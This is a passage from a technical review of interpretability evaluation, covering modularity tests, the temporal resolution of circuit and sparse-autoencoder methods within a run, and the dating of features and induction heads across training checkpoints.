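Bushnaq and colleagues tested modularity most directly by editing a piece that was active at the start of emoticons. They rewrote its output so that the model would complete emoticons as a surprised face, ":o", and compared this edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this case because a few pieces seemed to deal only with emoticons, so the test shows that such an edit is possible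 but isn't a fair sample of how separate the pieces are.

### A virtue or an assumption?

Researchers disagree about whether a good explanation has to be modular. The argument for modularity is mainly practical. Soligo and colleagues point out that large models have too many neurons to explain one by one and that few neurons mean much in isolation. Bushnaq and colleagues want to understand small parts separately and then combine the results, which works only if a part does the same thing whether the others are on or off. An explanation that requires a person to consider the whole network at once is of little use for repairing the network.

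One argument against rewarding modularity is that a network may not be modular. Bushnaq and colleagues say they assume some modularity, because no one could divide a network into separable units if it used all its mechanisms equally on every input. Saha and colleagues' overlapping tasks show what can go wrong when the assumption is false. Suppose one method finds that a network uses the same machinery to compare two stimuli with and without a delay, and another method finds two separate modules. The first finding is correct, but a score that rewards modularity would favour the second.

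A low score doesn't prove that the assumption is false, either. The tanh networks looked non-modular until someone searched for directions instead of neurons. Lesions also failed to reveal the separate parts of Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, because each game used many of them at once. A double dissociation can reveal modules only if the researcher picks tasks that use different ones.

It is therefore better to test whether an explanation is right about modularity than to reward it for finding modules. If an explanation assigns two jobs to separate parts, a double dissociation should confirm it. If it assigns them a shared part, ablating that part should damage both. A method should get credit for a correct explanation in either case, so it has to be tested on both modular and non-modular networks. No established benchmark does this yet, though Saha and colleagues' controls come close.

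It can be hard to tell whether a network is modular, even when it is built from separate blocks. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tests six groups of experts, fixed in advance, in one such model, Command A+. Only the group for Arabic was a module everywhere it could be tested. For each of the other five, the result depended on the collection of texts, the metric or the statistical method, so a study that used only one combination could have reported modules that a study using another would have rejected.

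## Temporal resolution within a single run

A double dissociation can show that two parts of a network do separate jobs, but not when each does its job. A method's temporal resolution is the shortest interval within which it can distinguish two states or determine when a change happened.

Resolution differs from the sampling interval, which is the time between measurements, and from the span, which is the total time they cover. The agent that booked a train for Tuesday took nine steps. If a decoder reads the agent's activations after every step, the sampling interval is one step and the span is nine. But if the decoder has to pool three consecutive steps to get a reliable answer, its resolution is about three steps, because it can't place the decision more precisely than that.

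Frequent sampling doesn't guarantee correct timing either. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) tested attribution methods on intensive-care data with five-minute time steps. Some methods designed for time series tended to produce significant attributions only after a patient's failure event.

### Which clock?

Researchers date events inside AI systems on at least six clocks:

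| Clock | One tick |
|---|---|
| Layer depth | One layer of the network |
| Token position | One token of text |
| Recurrent step | One update of a recurrent network's internal state |
| Denoising step | One round of noise removal in an image generator |
| Agent step | One message, tool call or result |
| Training step | One update of the network's weights |

A resolution of "one step" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies what counts as a step, because one agent step can contain thousands of tokens. The order of events can also differ depending on whether they are sorted by token position or by when they are computed. A transformer usually processes all the tokens in a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time, so layer 5 at the last token runs before layer 20 at the first token.

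Readers also need to know whether a model's timesteps count up or down. Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, reports that some attention heads in an image generator are most active at t = 900 and others at t = 600. The generator counts down from 1,000, so the heads that peak at 900 act first. The word "temporal" can also refer to training. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, call their method "causal-temporal" because it follows circuits from one training checkpoint to another.

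In recurrent networks that model brains, the researcher also chooses how much real time each step represents. *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* (2023) warns that dividing continuous time into steps can misrepresent the timing of individual nerve impulses. If each step represents 20 milliseconds, no analysis of the network can time an event more precisely than that.

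No standard benchmark appears to score temporal resolution. Some agent benchmarks check whether a method picks the right step, and the trajectory metrics described earlier compare a system's whole trajectory with the predicted one. The nearest thing to a standard test is *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), which uses artificial data with known signals. It measures precision (how much of what a method highlights carries signal) and recall (how much of the signal the method highlights). The methods generally failed to identify reliably which features mattered when, mainly because their scores didn't separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a feature. Scoring the time steps first and then the features within each step improved the results substantially. But precision and recall don't measure how close together two events can be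 before a method can no longer distinguish them.

### How averaging hides a mechanism

Many circuit-finding methods give each connection a single score for the whole text. Suppose a researcher measures how much three connections contribute to the right answer at each of five tokens:

| Connection | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Average | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
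| A | 0 | +3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 4 |

Connection A helps at the second token and hurts equally at the fourth, so its average effect is zero and the researcher would leave it out of the circuit. If the effects add up, ablating A at every token wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the answer would stay the same. Ablating it only at the second token would lower the score by 3. The average also ranks B above C, although C has the largest effect at any single token.

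In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both problems in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They ranked all connections twice, letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions in one ranking but not in the other. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. When they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data, the difference was only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. Replacing the sum over positions with the largest effect at any position changed the top 1% by 17.5%.

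### Circuits that keep track of position

Haklay and colleagues' position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each connection separately at each token. It also scores connections between tokens, which run through attention heads. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with a key from every position up to that point, and copies in a mixture of the corresponding values. PEAP replaces one query, key or value with its counterfactual version and calculates how the head's output would change. Like ordinary edge attribution patching, it then multiplies this change by a slope to estimate the effect on the answer. A circuit can then include a head's link from the seventh token to the third without including the same link at every other position.

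The first test used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 41. On GPT-2 Small, PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with "orders-of-magnitude fewer edges". Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since an ordinary circuit includes each of its edges at every position. Position-aware circuits also did better at identifying indirect objects and, in Llama-3-8B, on a test of gender bias.

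Averaging over examples is harder when the texts differ in length, because the fifth token may be a name in one text and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled spans, so that "War" and the longer "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can also make these divisions. When it was given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-made divisions. Without that information, it put all four digits of the event's starting year into one span. The human version separated the first two digits from the last two, and small circuits based on it were more faithful.

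Using spans makes the resolution coarser. The method adds up the effects within each span, so opposite effects can cancel, as they did in connection A. The spans also have to come in the same order in every text. Because Haklay and colleagues score their circuits by faithfulness, the results are good evidence that position matters but only indirect evidence that each connection has the right position.

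### Silencing neurons for a few steps

In a recurrent network, a researcher can intervene at some steps and leave the rest alone. A windowed ablation sets a chosen group of neurons to zero for w steps, from step a to step a + w − 1, and then lets the network run normally. Moving the window along the run shows when the network depends on those neurons.

Suppose a network receives a signal at step 11 and must report it at step 40, and one group of neurons stores the signal in between. If a researcher silences the group for 20 steps at a time, the report gets worse whether the window is steps 1–20 or steps 21–40, so the researcher knows only that storage began somewhere in the first 20 steps. With five-step windows, the earliest window in which silencing harms the report is steps 11–15.

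Shorter windows have two drawbacks. They can miss a group that a longer window would catch, because other neurons with a copy of the signal may restore it after the group is briefly silenced. They also require more tests. With 50 groups and a run of 60 steps, 20-step windows require 150 tests and one-step windows require 3,000. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 8 false positives in the first case and 150 in the second.

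*Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) instead keeps its interventions on for 60 steps. The network it studies normally switches between two groups of internal states. Suppressing certain "kick neurons", or the noisy input that drives them, stopped the switching, and strengthening them made the network overshoot. Interfering with control neurons left the switching intact. This is good evidence that the kick neurons cause the switches, but an intervention that lasts for the whole run can't show at which steps they are needed.

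*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* combines windowed interventions with an estimate of how strongly each neuron influences the others at each step. It recovers known circuits in an artificial network that stores a position on a ring, then examines networks that remember one of two states and change how they treat new input when the context changes. During a change of context, the memory circuit stayed stable while a separate circuit that controls the input reorganized. An average over the whole run would not have distinguished the two.

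A later version of the work, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, reports recovering circuits with high precision from tasks with known mechanisms. In a network trained on data from the visual system, it also found contributions that were limited to particular times and that static analyses had missed. However, the estimates of influence assume that small changes have proportional effects, and *Analysing Rescaling, Discretisation, and Linearisation in RNNs for Neural System Modelling* cautions that this assumption can oversimplify strongly non-linear behaviour.

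### Why standard SAEs ignore order

A language model's activation at one token reflects the text before it, but a standard SAE learns from each activation separately. Its training loss is a sum with one term per token, so shuffling the activations would not change the total. The loss therefore does not reward the SAE for using the same features for neighbouring tokens.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, express this as an assumption about probabilities:

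P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

Here zₜ is the set of feature values at token t. The formula implies that the features at one token provide no information about those at the next, and that a typical token needs as many features at the end of a text as at the start. Neither holds for the language models tested, in which the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variation in an activation, and activations became more complex as the text went on.

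Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same kind of persistence in individual features. After a feature activated, the model's later activations still pointed partly in that feature's direction. The effect faded more slowly in real documents than in sequences of unrelated sentences, so it depends on the whole document, not only the current sentence.

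### Separating slow content from fast

Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

activation at t = part predictable from earlier tokens + new part

An attention layer learns to predict part of each activation from earlier ones, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the remainder. The predictable part should carry slowly changing content such as the topic, and the remainder should carry what the current word adds.

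To test this, they separated the slow and fast fluctuations in the model's activations and measured how similar each was to the output of each method, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What they compared | Similarity to slow part | Similarity to fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The separation is clear, though some of it is built in, because a part made from many earlier tokens will tend to change slowly.

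Another test used 50 stories with well-defined events, written by GPT-5. The predictable part was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events, while standard SAEs showed little similarity in either case. A signal that drifted steadily regardless of events could also pass this test, since tokens from the same event are usually closer together. Comparing same-event and different-event pairs that are the same number of tokens apart would rule that out. The test also doesn't measure how many tokens off a method is when it locates an event boundary.

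The causal evidence is mixed. The model read a 500-word random walk around a map of nine places, each named with an ordinary word. Lubana and colleagues then edited the model's activation so that it would represent a different place on the map. Edits using the predictable part changed the model's next words as expected for four of the nine places. Edits using the other representations they tried worked for none of the places.

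Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary SAE design but reserve 20% of the features for high-level content. An extra training term rewards these features for being similar at neighbouring tokens and different across unrelated texts. The score for smoothness is

S = average over active features of the largest value of |change in feature| / |change in activation| between neighbouring tokens

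The average also runs over texts, and lower values mean smoother features. Luo and colleagues later retrained the method on the same layers of the same two models:

| Model | Study | High-level features | Low-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia | Luo and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma | Bhalla and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma | Luo and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.15 |

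The results agree for Gemma, but the order is reversed for Pythia, so the separation may depend on details of training. Although Luo and colleagues have a competing method, the disagreement is still a reason not to rely on one set of scores.

Smoothness is also a poor substitute for temporal resolution. A feature that never changed would get a perfect score of 0 but couldn't show when anything happened. In one of Bhalla and colleagues' variants, the training term compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. Accuracy at identifying which text a token came from, using the features, then rose by 0.11, while accuracy at identifying its part of speech fell by 0.10.

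In a more direct test, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features changed clearly at the joins, though some stayed active in later, unrelated passages. They suggest that this happens because the model itself still represents the earlier text. Because the positions of the joins are known, a researcher could turn this test into a score by counting how many tokens after a join each feature switches.

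Luo and colleagues object that both methods decide in advance which part should be slow. In their Persistent SAE, every feature learns its own rate:

state at t = λ × state at t − 1 + (1 − λ) × activation at t

A feature with λ = 0 follows the current token, and a feature with λ close to 1 changes slowly. On Gemma, the slowest 1% of features had a smoothness of 0.03 and the fastest half had 0.18. In a test on recorded agent runs, a separate model read texts that contained malicious instructions. Fast features detected an instruction best when it appeared, but slow features retained a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later.

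That memory makes timing less precise. If λ is 0.99 and a feature switches on and stays on, its state takes 69 tokens to reach half its final level, and just as long to fall by half after the feature switches off. A researcher who wants to know when the feature changed should look at its activation at each token instead of its accumulated state.

### Giving up fine timing

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the result. Each turn then has a fixed number of features, however long it is. They compared this with an ordinary per-token SAE and with a nested version that learns both levels at once:

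| Measure | Turn-averaged | Per-token | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rebuilding the turn's average | 0.097 | 0.355 | 0.116 |
| Error in rebuilding single tokens | 1.799 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| Picking the right text out of ten | 73.9% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| Comparisons won for describing the turn more fully | 87.9% | 67.0% | 31.5% |

A method that always guessed zero would have an error of 1, so the turn-averaged SAE does worse than that on single tokens. It is much better at describing what a turn is about, as judged by a language model, but that result depends on how the judge is set up. The turn-averaged SAE won 63% to 83% of comparisons in three of the four setups tested and 49%, about chance, in the other.

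Mapping how features influence each other by turn instead of by token makes the map much smaller. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, a map across four layers has about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. But if a model starts to refuse a request halfway through a long answer, a map by turn can't show where.

Researchers can also choose intermediate lengths. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on averages over 32 to 512 tokens. In a random sample of features, 34.8% represented a general concept, compared with 17.2% for a per-token SAE. Another version, which predicts the neighbouring passage, matched passages from the same document better than a Temporal SAE did (77.0% against 64.1%). These gains may outweigh the loss of timing information for researchers who want to know what a passage is about.

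### What a fair test of timing needs

A fair test needs events planted at known times. *TempShap* (2026) nearly does this for models that forecast time series. In one artificial dataset, one feature mattered only 8 to 11 steps before the forecast and another only 16 to 19 steps before it, so the correct centres were 9.5 and 17.5. Three versions of the method placed them at 9.3 to 9.7 and 16.8 to 17.0, an error of at most 0.7 steps. But the centres were eight steps apart and the signals belonged to different features, so the result doesn't show how close two events can be before the method merges them.

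The test also needs a tolerance and a false-alarm rate, fixed in advance. Suppose a researcher takes 200 texts of 1,000 tokens each and plants one change of topic in 100 of them. A method reports a change within 10 tokens of the correct place in 85 texts and makes 40 other reports across the 200 texts. Its hit rate is 85%, with 0.2 false alarms per 1,000 tokens. The false-alarm rate is needed because a method could get a perfect hit rate by reporting a change at every tenth token.

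The researcher can measure resolution by planting two changes in each text and moving them closer together. If the method detects both changes in at least 90% of texts when they are 30 tokens apart, but not when they are 20 apart, its resolution is between 20 and 30 tokens at that false-alarm rate. A constant delay is a separate error, because a method that is always 15 tokens late can still distinguish two nearby changes, and the researcher can correct for the delay.

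A researcher who inserts a change into the text knows where it occurs, but not when the model registers it. If a new topic becomes clear only after 12 tokens, a method that reports it 12 tokens late may be right. Networks built to contain a known mechanism avoid this problem, because the researcher knows at which step each internal value changes. In an ordinary language model, the researcher can patch activations just before and just after the reported moment and check whether the two patches affect the model's behaviour differently.

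## Temporal resolution across training

The timing question also applies to training, which takes much longer than a single run of the network. Mechanisms form over thousands of weight updates. To find out when a mechanism appeared, researchers usually have to work from checkpoints, the copies of the model that its developers saved during training.

### What a date means

Suppose a model's first four checkpoints are from steps 0, 1,000, 10,000 and 40,000. A researcher looks for a certain feature in each and first finds it at step 10,000. If the search is reliable, the feature appeared between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a window of 9,000 steps. For a feature first found at step 40,000, the window is 30,000 steps. The researcher would miss a feature that appeared at step 12,000 and vanished by step 35,000. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a real temporary change, a dip in which a language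 model does worse than chance and worse than at both earlier and later checkpoints.

The date also depends on what the researcher counts as the event. Small networks that learn arithmetic sometimes memorise their examples first and start solving new problems only much later, a pattern called grokking. Barez and colleagues explain that the mechanism for solving new problems grows gradually while test accuracy stays low. Accuracy jumps only when this mechanism takes over from memorisation, so the mechanism starts to form well before the behaviour changes.

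A coarse score can also make steady progress look sudden. If an answer has ten tokens and the model must get all of them right, raising its accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the share of correct answers from about 11% to 60%.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Many of these studies use Pythia because its developers released 154 checkpoints per model: at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and then at every 1,000th step. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so checkpoints after step 1,000 are about 2.1 billion tokens apart.

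Other models have larger gaps. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compares three models with about a billion active parameters, using ten checkpoints of each. The first public checkpoint is at 2 million tokens for Pythia, 2 billion for OLMo and 20 billion for OLMoE. OLMoE already has induction heads, which copy repeated text, at its first checkpoint, so 20 billion tokens is only an upper limit on when they formed.

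Xu also dated attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token. In OLMo, Xu found induction heads at 23 billion tokens, and sinks made up most of the heads by 264 billion, about 11 times as many tokens. The sinks spread between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, so they clearly came after the induction heads, but the true ratio could be as low as 5. In Pythia, both first appear at about 6 billion tokens, and Xu notes that closer checkpoints might separate them.

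Widely spaced checkpoints can change the description of what happened during training, as well as the estimates of when it happened. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) summarises a small network's training by the leading directions of change between checkpoints. The directions found at 100-step spacing had an overlap of 0.85 with those found at 200-step spacing and 0.53 with those found at 1,000-step spacing, where 1 would mean identical directions.

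Researchers who train their own networks can go back and save the model at steps they missed. For example, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recorded a few statistics every 100 steps without saving the model, then chose which steps to save. It repeated the training from the same random seed, saved the model only at those steps, and checked that the second run matched the first exactly. This method requires a second training run and works only if the training is perfectly reproducible.

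A mechanism may also fail to form before training ends. Suppose it forms at steps 100, 200 and 300 in three runs but hasn't formed by step 500, when training ends, in two others. The median of the three successful runs is 200, but the median of all five is 300, because the two unfinished runs count as later than step 500. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) tested this correction by doubling the length of its runs. Medians that ignored the unfinished runs had been 15–19% too low, while the corrected medians exactly matched those from the longer runs in all three cases.

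### Induction heads

The formation of induction heads is the best-known transition that has been dated within training. If a text contains "A B" and later reaches "A" again, an induction head uses the earlier "A B" to raise the probability that "B" comes next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came before.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed 34 language models through training. They measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss at the 500th token of a text from its loss at the 50th. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that in every model with more than one layer, this gain rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump.

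This date doesn't apply to all models. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple formula based on batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) places the transition at 1 to 4 billion tokens in two Pythia models. The public checkpoints closest to those limits are at steps 512 and 2,000, with only one between them, so they can't narrow the range much further.

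A whole model can change suddenly even when its individual heads change gradually. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction heads and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

The heads that do the copying can change after the ability appears. Xu found that the circuit had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final one when it first formed. Other measures of overlap can make a changing circuit look more stable. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) divides the number of shared neurons by the size of the smaller set, and reports that later sets are largely subsets of earlier ones. If a set of 100 neurons shrinks to 30 of its original members, this measure is 1, but the Jaccard index is 0.3.

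### One dictionary for several checkpoints

To follow a feature through training, a researcher has to match it from one checkpoint to the next. Separately trained SAEs don't provide these matches, because each learns its own list of features. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns one shared list from several checkpoints at once. Each feature has a single activation for a given token but a separate direction for each checkpoint.

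Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They then asked when each feature mattered for choosing the right verb form, such as "have" or "has". A feature's indirect effect, E, is how far ablating it shifts the model's preference from the right form to the wrong one. Their proposed score, the relative indirect effect (RelIE), gives each checkpoint its share of the total:

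RelIE at checkpoint c = |E at c| / sum of |E| over all the checkpoints

These are some of the scores for Pythia at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens:

| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "Man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

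Early features generally responded to particular word fragments, and later ones to grammatical categories. New features kept gaining importance after accuracy had levelled off, so a researcher who tracked only accuracy would have missed these changes.

The score ignores the size of the total effect and the sign of each effect. Bayazit and colleagues limit the first problem by leaving out features with small effects. Because the sign is ignored, a feature with effects of +0.2, 0 and −0.2 at three checkpoints scores 0.5, 0 and 0.5. It therefore looks equally important at the first and last checkpoints, although it helps at one and does harm at the other.

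Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, then checked the estimates by ablating the top features. In one comparison of the checkpoints at 4 and 286 billion tokens, RelIE had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the ablation results, against 0.69 for an older score based on the length of each feature's direction. This is good evidence that the estimates are accurate, but weaker evidence that the crosscoder found the right features, because RelIE and the ablations use the same dictionary.

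The checkpoints are too far apart to date features precisely. A feature that matters only at the last checkpoint could have become important at any point between 4 and 286 billion tokens, which is 94% of the training run. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around visible changes in accuracy and activations, and they acknowledge that this choice can affect their conclusions. The crosscoder was also least accurate at the last checkpoint. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.54 at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.03 at the first. The difference is partly because the early model already predicted poorly.

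### Matching separate dictionaries

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained a separate SAE at each of the seven checkpoints in the opening example, for four layers of two Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. They recorded every feature's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and paired features from neighbouring checkpoints to maximise the total correlation. A pair counted as the same feature if its correlation was at least 0.5. A feature without a partner at the previous checkpoint counted as born, and one without a partner at the next as dead.

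They then selected broad features that lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. There were 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. To test whether these features carry the model's behaviour, they ablated all of them at once and did the same with comparison groups of similar size. The table shows the increase in loss, with 95% intervals:

| Ablated features | 160 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
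|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Similarly broad but shorter-lived | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Low in the hierarchy of features | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the larger model, the lasting features clearly mattered most. In the smaller one, the intervals for lasting and shorter-lived features overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

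The result is less impressive on a closer look at the smaller model. An automatic labelling procedure had low confidence in 19 of the 51 lasting features, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters. Ablating those 19 together raised the loss by 0.91, while ablating the other 32 together, which people could readily interpret, raised it by only 0.001.

### Matching errors that look like change

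Matching errors can make a feature that persists look as if it died and a new one was born. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features that never change, and the matching procedure misses 20% of them at each comparison. Each comparison will then produce 200 false deaths and 200 false births. If the errors are independent, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the features will appear to survive all five comparisons from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

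These errors can also create a false slowdown. Two hundred false births in the first 1,000 steps are 0.2 per step, but the same number in the next 9,000 steps is about 0.02 per step, so the apparent birth rate falls ninefold only because the second interval is longer. This matters for Stecher and colleagues' finding that features form and disappear about 40 times faster per step in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Some of that slowdown is probably real, since their raw count of births in the smaller model also fell about eightfold from the first comparison to the second.

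The SAE can also fail. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's overall loss kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's output was worse than replacing them with their average. Most of the layer's variation now lay in about 13 dimensions, but the disappearance of features from the SAE doesn't show that the model had lost the corresponding information. Training the SAE on ten times as much data gave almost the same number of features.

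A researcher can estimate the rate of false births and deaths by training two SAEs on the same checkpoint and matching their features. The model is identical, so every unmatched feature would be a false birth or death. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds and found similar numbers of lasting features, within 12%, but the features themselves may differ between seeds.

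Crosscoders avoid this matching step. However, someone still has to check that a shared feature means the same thing at every checkpoint.

### A geometric measure at 154 checkpoints

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tracked components instead of features across all 154 checkpoints of the Pythia model with a billion parameters. This avoids the problem of matching features between checkpoints, because an attention head keeps its place in the network. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings of nested brackets. The researchers used interventions to identify a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 components.

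They compared two quantities for each component over training. The first, a causal measure, was how much the model's predictions changed when they ablated the component. The second, a geometric measure, was the Fisher trace, which is how quickly the predictions change under small random changes to the component's weights. If the two rise and fall together, researchers could use the Fisher trace to look for when a component becomes important, without having to choose a replacement value for an ablation.

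Correlations between curves over training are easy to misread, because many quantities rise or fall steadily as a model improves. Consider these two:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quantity | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Second quantity | 10 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 18 |

Both quantities rise at every checkpoint, so their rank correlation is 1. But the first rises by 1, 2, 1 and 2 between checkpoints, and the second by 3, 1, 3 and 1. The second rises less whenever the first rises more, so the correlation between their changes is −1.

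Ji and colleagues therefore also compared changes between neighbouring checkpoints and corrected for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. With these corrections, the typical correlation was 0.15 for the values themselves and 0.51 for the changes.

Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so 154 of them provide much less evidence than 154 independent measurements. Resampling single checkpoints would ignore this and make the margin of error too small. Ji and colleagues instead used a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of 16 consecutive checkpoints. They left six checkpoints out of the statistics because they had used them to choose settings, and the remaining 148 amount to only about nine full blocks. Even so, the bootstrap interval for the changes was above zero for 88% of components.

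Block resampling can't rule out a common cause. Ji and colleagues found that each component's Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.50 with the typical ablation effect across all components, almost the same as its correlation with the component's own ablation effect. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend across the whole model, and the Fisher trace is a poor guide to when a particular component became important.

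Another geometric measure, based on small changes in the size of a component's output, correlated at 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect and was specific to the component. These results are less surprising given that ablation reduces the same output to zero.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether geometry tracks interactions between components. If ablating one head changes the output by 0.1, ablating another changes it by 0.1, and ablating both changes it by 0.5, the interaction is the extra 0.3. They measured the part of each interaction that a linear approximation doesn't predict, and compared it over training with a geometric measure of how much one component alters the network's response to the other. The correlation was 0.14 to 0.16 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs. The difference appeared on three separate sets of inputs, but it is too small to help much in determining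 when an interaction arose.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the last checkpoint, a related geometric estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with ablation effects across components on the artificial strings, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Changing the training run

Observing checkpoints can show that two things appeared together, but not that either depended on the other. Ablating a head in a finished model can't show this either, because it tests only what the model relies on after training. Researchers have to change the training and see what still develops.

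Olsson and colleagues did this for induction heads in 2022. As Barez and colleagues describe it, they altered the architecture so that a single layer could form the circuit. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit caused the jump in the score.

However, the score may not measure everything people mean by learning from context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models need the transition for tasks that copying can't solve. For example, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to answer "Cairo".

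One study trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The first model was trained normally. The second model's loss excluded every token that it could have predicted by copying from an earlier match, which was 31.7% of tokens, so its training rewarded copying much less.

By the end of training, its accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 attention heads developed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and the pattern emerged gradually over 1,800 steps. Its score for using context no longer rose suddenly.

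To test whether the loss of copying came simply from learning from fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. At that point it copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model whose training rewarded copying less.

The model that copied poorly still learned tasks like the one with capitals at about the same time as the ordinary model. When the examples in the prompt never contained the answer, it averaged 22.1% over 34 tasks, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. The sharp transition therefore marks when copying develops, and these other abilities can develop without that transition. The model could still copy weakly, though, so the experiment doesn't show that they can develop without any induction heads. The main comparison used only one random seed,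 but two more seeds and a larger model showed similar trends.

Researchers can also change the training data for only part of a run, much as a windowed ablation silences neurons for a few steps. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that learned to tell animals from plants first and mammals from birds later. They estimated how much each training example affected the network's loss on the others at each point in training. The example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows in the first stage but hindered it in the second. To test such estimates, they removed single examples during short windows of training. This changed the loss most when the window covered the stage at which the example's estimated influence peaked. Such experiments can show when particular training data matter, but each window needs its own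 training run. Covering 143,000 steps with 500-step windows, for example, would take 286 runs.

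## Scoring explanations of agents made of many parts

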